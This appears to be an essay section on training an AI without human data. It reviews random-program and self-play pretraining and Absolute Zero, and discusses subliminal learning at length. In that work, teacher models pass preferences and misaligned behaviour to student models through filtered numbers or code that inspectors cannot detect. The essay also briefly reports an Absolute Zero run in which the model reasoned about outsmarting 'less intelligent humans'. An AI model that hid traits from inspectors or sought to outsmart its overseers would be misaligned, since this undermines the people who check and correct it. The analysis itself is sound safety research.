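A model can learn to write numerical code without much prose. But these are narrow skills, and completing a loop is much easier than solving an open problem in physics. A system trained only on this kind of material would also be useless for most of what people pay programmers to do, and nobody could explain a task to it in English. Proponents of STEM AI already accept much of this. They might not accept a training set so small that the system never becomes capable enough to be worth building.

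### Random programs

Generated programs would solve the shortage, because a computer can produce as many as anyone wants, and they need not have any human application. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. His method predicts how a sequence continues by considering every program that could have produced it and giving a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so that shorter programs count more. Nobody can carry out this calculation in full, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it.

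"Learning Universal Predictors" trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions that can express any computation, given enough memory. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. The networks learned to predict the next symbol from the output alone, without seeing the programs. Larger networks predicted better. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also did slightly better than chance on unfamiliar tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

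A random program could print the works of Shakespeare or apply the overtime rules. But if the seven instructions are equally likely, the chance of generating a particular program of 100 instructions is 7^(−100), or roughly 1 in 10^84. The networks trained on 64 million sequences at most. Many different programs would implement the same rule, which improves the odds, but not nearly enough to make one likely to appear among that many sequences.

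Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, used random neural networks in place of random programs. He passed random characters through a network with random weights, which made the noise partly predictable, then passed some of the output through more random networks to make the patterns richer. He trained a transformer on about 20 million of the resulting strings and tested it, without further training, on Wikipedia, a German book and a JavaScript library.

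The model did much better than chance on all of these. It also beat a simple statistical method that looks at the last few characters and counts what usually follows them in the same passage. It can't have learned any English, but it had learned to pick up patterns from the text it was given, for instance that characters common at the start of a passage will probably be common at the end. It still failed at some very easy tasks, such as predicting six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse.

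Bloem's claim that a model trained this way is guaranteed to contain no sensitive data and no social biases from data is nearly right, but he tuned some of his settings on samples of real text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) did something similar with web text and DNA in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, and acknowledge it as limited leakage. If you try 100 combinations of settings and keep the one that does best on English, your choice leaks at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits about English into the model.

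Cowsik and colleagues improved the method by training the program generator as well. Two small networks start from random weights. The generator writes programs, and the learner is trained to predict their output. The generator earns a reward when its program would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been learning, so programs that are too easy or too random to predict earn little. By round 512 the generator had found a program for the Fibonacci numbers, for which purely random sampling would be expected to need more than 53,000 rounds. As the researchers used more computing power, the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music, although it had trained on none of them.

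They explain this by dividing what a model learns into structure common to many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting, and "contingent information", the facts about one particular world. Their method supplies only the structure. This is the right division for a human-free corpus, because overtime, spam and lookalike letters are all contingent.

However, these systems are tiny, and the largest model in the self-play experiments had fewer than 25 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a modest language model. Most research on artificial data also uses it to prepare models for training on human text, which would defeat the purpose here. Lee (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, reports that briefly training on patterns generated by simple grid-based rules improved later language modelling by up to 6 per cent. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found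 that repeating a limited supply of natural text worked better than the artificial data it tested, and that models gradually lost what they had learned from the artificial data.

### Absolute Zero and its base model

A more capable system with a similar name shows how easily human text gets into such systems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent programming tasks and then solve them. Each task supplies two of three things (a program, an input and an output), and the model has to work out the third. A Python interpreter checks the answers without human help.

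The model also receives a reward for setting useful tasks. The reward for a task is the fraction of the model's attempts that fail, but it is zero if the model always or never solves the task. A task solved a quarter of the time gives a reward of 0.75. The only example the researchers supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged, and they say even that was unnecessary.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6 and on mathematics from 23.9 to 39.1. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which was trained on human-written problems.

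But the Qwen model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. "Zero data" describes only the second stage of training. The effects of the first stage appear in the self-made tasks, where those that require a missing program come with a description in ordinary language, and in the plans the model often wrote for itself as comments. A version that began with Llama 3.1 occasionally produced reasoning that worried the researchers. One such passage described the aim of a task as outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans. Neither the concept of humans nor the idea of wanting to outsmart them could have come from the task format.

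### Why programs written by language models don't qualify

A developer might still hope to generate training programs with a language model. The model could write millions of sorting routines and equation solvers, a canonicalizer could clean them, and a new system could learn from the result without itself reading any human text.

Experiments on subliminal learning give a reason for doubt. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then used the lists to train a "student", a fresh copy of the same underlying model. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, doing so more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The same happened when the teacher wrote short Python programs, even though the researchers had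 told it to avoid comments and unusual names and had removed every program in which another model found the slightest reference to owls.

Worse traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher was trained on insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly in general. A student trained on the numbers it generated gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control students, even though numbers with bad associations, such as 666, had been removed.

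A simplified case shows how it can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's extra training shifts its weights by a small amount d. For whatever inputs the student will train on, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs have shifted by Jd. The student now takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error and a step size of η, its weights move by ηJᵀJd. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, take the inner product with d:

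d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

It can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and unless Jd is zero, the student moves partly in the same direction. The inputs can be about anything. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different J and the argument no longer holds.

The experiments mostly fit this. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) originally reported that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. The 2026 version extends this to models whose behaviour closely matches. Preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have a common starting point, but not reliably between other pairs.

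This condition helps the developer, because a system that starts from random weights doesn't share a base model with the language model that wrote its training data, so the strongest form of the effect wouldn't occur. Later work has weakened the condition but not overturned it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on numbers and counted the students that developed a stronger preference than any control. When student and teacher shared a base model, 97 per cent did, with a typical gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent did, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

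Other results point to a small but uneven effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student of a cat-loving Qwen teacher named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80 per cent for a Qwen student, though each setting had only one run. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found no transfer of letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because each model represents a trait partly in its own way, so the traces left in unrelated data have little effect on other models.

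Canonicalization might not remove those traces. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that had the same number frequencies. In one family of models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained, and in another 5 to 36 per cent. A canonicalizer can't change the constants in a program, so it would preserve their frequencies too. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this with rewritten code.

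For a strict human-free corpus, the weakness of the effect between different models doesn't matter. The experiments show that a model's output can carry information about the model that no inspector finds, and the model got its habits from human text. A more capable student model might be able to use that information.

Another, much simpler problem is that a language model writes the sort of programs people write. If it is asked for a million varied programs, some will be payroll functions with a 40-hour week. If it is asked only for numerical routines, the mix will still reflect which problems people have thought worth solving.

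### What the choice of generator reveals

The designers of a random generator also leave traces. BrainPhoque is adapted from a language that a student invented in 1993, partly as a joke. Grau-Moya and colleagues gave it 17 output symbols to match the tests they planned to run, and skewed the sampling so that interesting programs, by their definition, turned up 137 times as often. The self-play system uses 8-bit bytes, a size that became standard in the 1960s largely because it suited letters and digits. Cowsik and colleagues also tried several rewards before choosing one.

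In theory, the choice of language could matter a great deal. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra code. If that code takes c bits, switching languages changes a program's weight by a factor of at most 2^c, which is a loose bound when c is large. For example, in a language with a built-in instruction for overtime pay, random programs would often apply overtime rules.

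However, a generator's output can't contain more information about people than its code does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because the output depends only on the code and on random numbers. A generator of 5 kilobytes, including its settings, can pass on at most 40,000 bits, no matter how many sequences it produces. Most of those bits will concern loops and memory. An engineer could read the whole generator in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a large collection of human code.

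Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that their generated programs don't necessarily favour the tasks people care about, whereas books and human-written code do. They would like to make the generator more useful by adjusting the sampling towards more "human-aligned outputs". Each such adjustment puts some information about people back into the programs.

Even with a perfect generator, the system would have no information about the physical world. To solve a protein's structure, it would need measurements of real proteins, and people choose what to measure. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, contains more entries for human proteins than for those of any other species.
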